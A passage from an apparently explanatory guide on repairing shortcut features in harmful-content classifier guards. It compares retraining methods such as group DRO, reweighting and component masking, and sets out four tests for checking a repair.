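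The method needs examples of errors the shortcut has already caused, so somebody has to discover the shortcut first. It would not have found the refusal problem by itself.

A developer could also train the finished classifier a little further on such counterexamples. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tried this on an image classifier that had learned to associate a small patch with cars. Before the repair, adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions. A small update with relevant counterexamples cut this to about 10.1% and raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%. The repaired classifier was still much more sensitive to the patch than a comparable classifier without the shortcut, which changed only 1.2% of its predictions. Nobody has compared this approach with component masking on the same guard.

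### Choosing a repair and testing it again

The best first step is to count the examples with each combination of label and feature. If a combination has none, the developer needs new examples of it, for instance from a crossed design, because reweighting and group DRO use only existing examples. If every combination has at least a few hundred reliably labeled examples, group DRO with early stopping has the best support among the methods that retrain the classifier, though the evidence comes from images and language inference. Reweighting is simpler and makes a useful comparison. If only a few hundred examples in total have group labels, the developer can keep them for validation and try Just Train Twice, after checking a sample of the error set for wrong labels.

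When developers know only the source of each example, they can try adversarial training or projection, but these methods can remove evidence of harm along with information about the source. They are worth trying only if most sources contain both labels, and even then Fomin's results give little reason to expect them to work well. Mixing sources within each class is probably a better use of effort.

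Component masking is the most promising option for a guard already in use if the shortcut is known and the developer has access to the weights. Someone who sees just the guard's scores can only move the threshold or correct the output, for example by counterfactual inference.

After any of these repairs, the developer should repeat four tests:

1. Make the controlled edits again, with wordings that played no part in the repair, and insert irrelevant sentences as a control. If flips from both kinds of sentence fall equally, the guard may just be flagging more texts.
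2. Measure recall and false positives on unedited texts. The old and new guards should have thresholds that give the same false-positive rate, so that a general shift towards "harmful" does not look like a repair.
3. Repeat the edits for every other suspected feature. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) warns that a model with several shortcuts may rely more on the others when training suppresses only some of them.
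4. Test on a held-out source that the developer did not use to choose the method or its settings.

If the repair involved retraining, the comparison should include several classifiers retrained with the repair and several retrained in the same way without it. Otherwise the developer may credit the repair with a difference caused by random variation between training runs.
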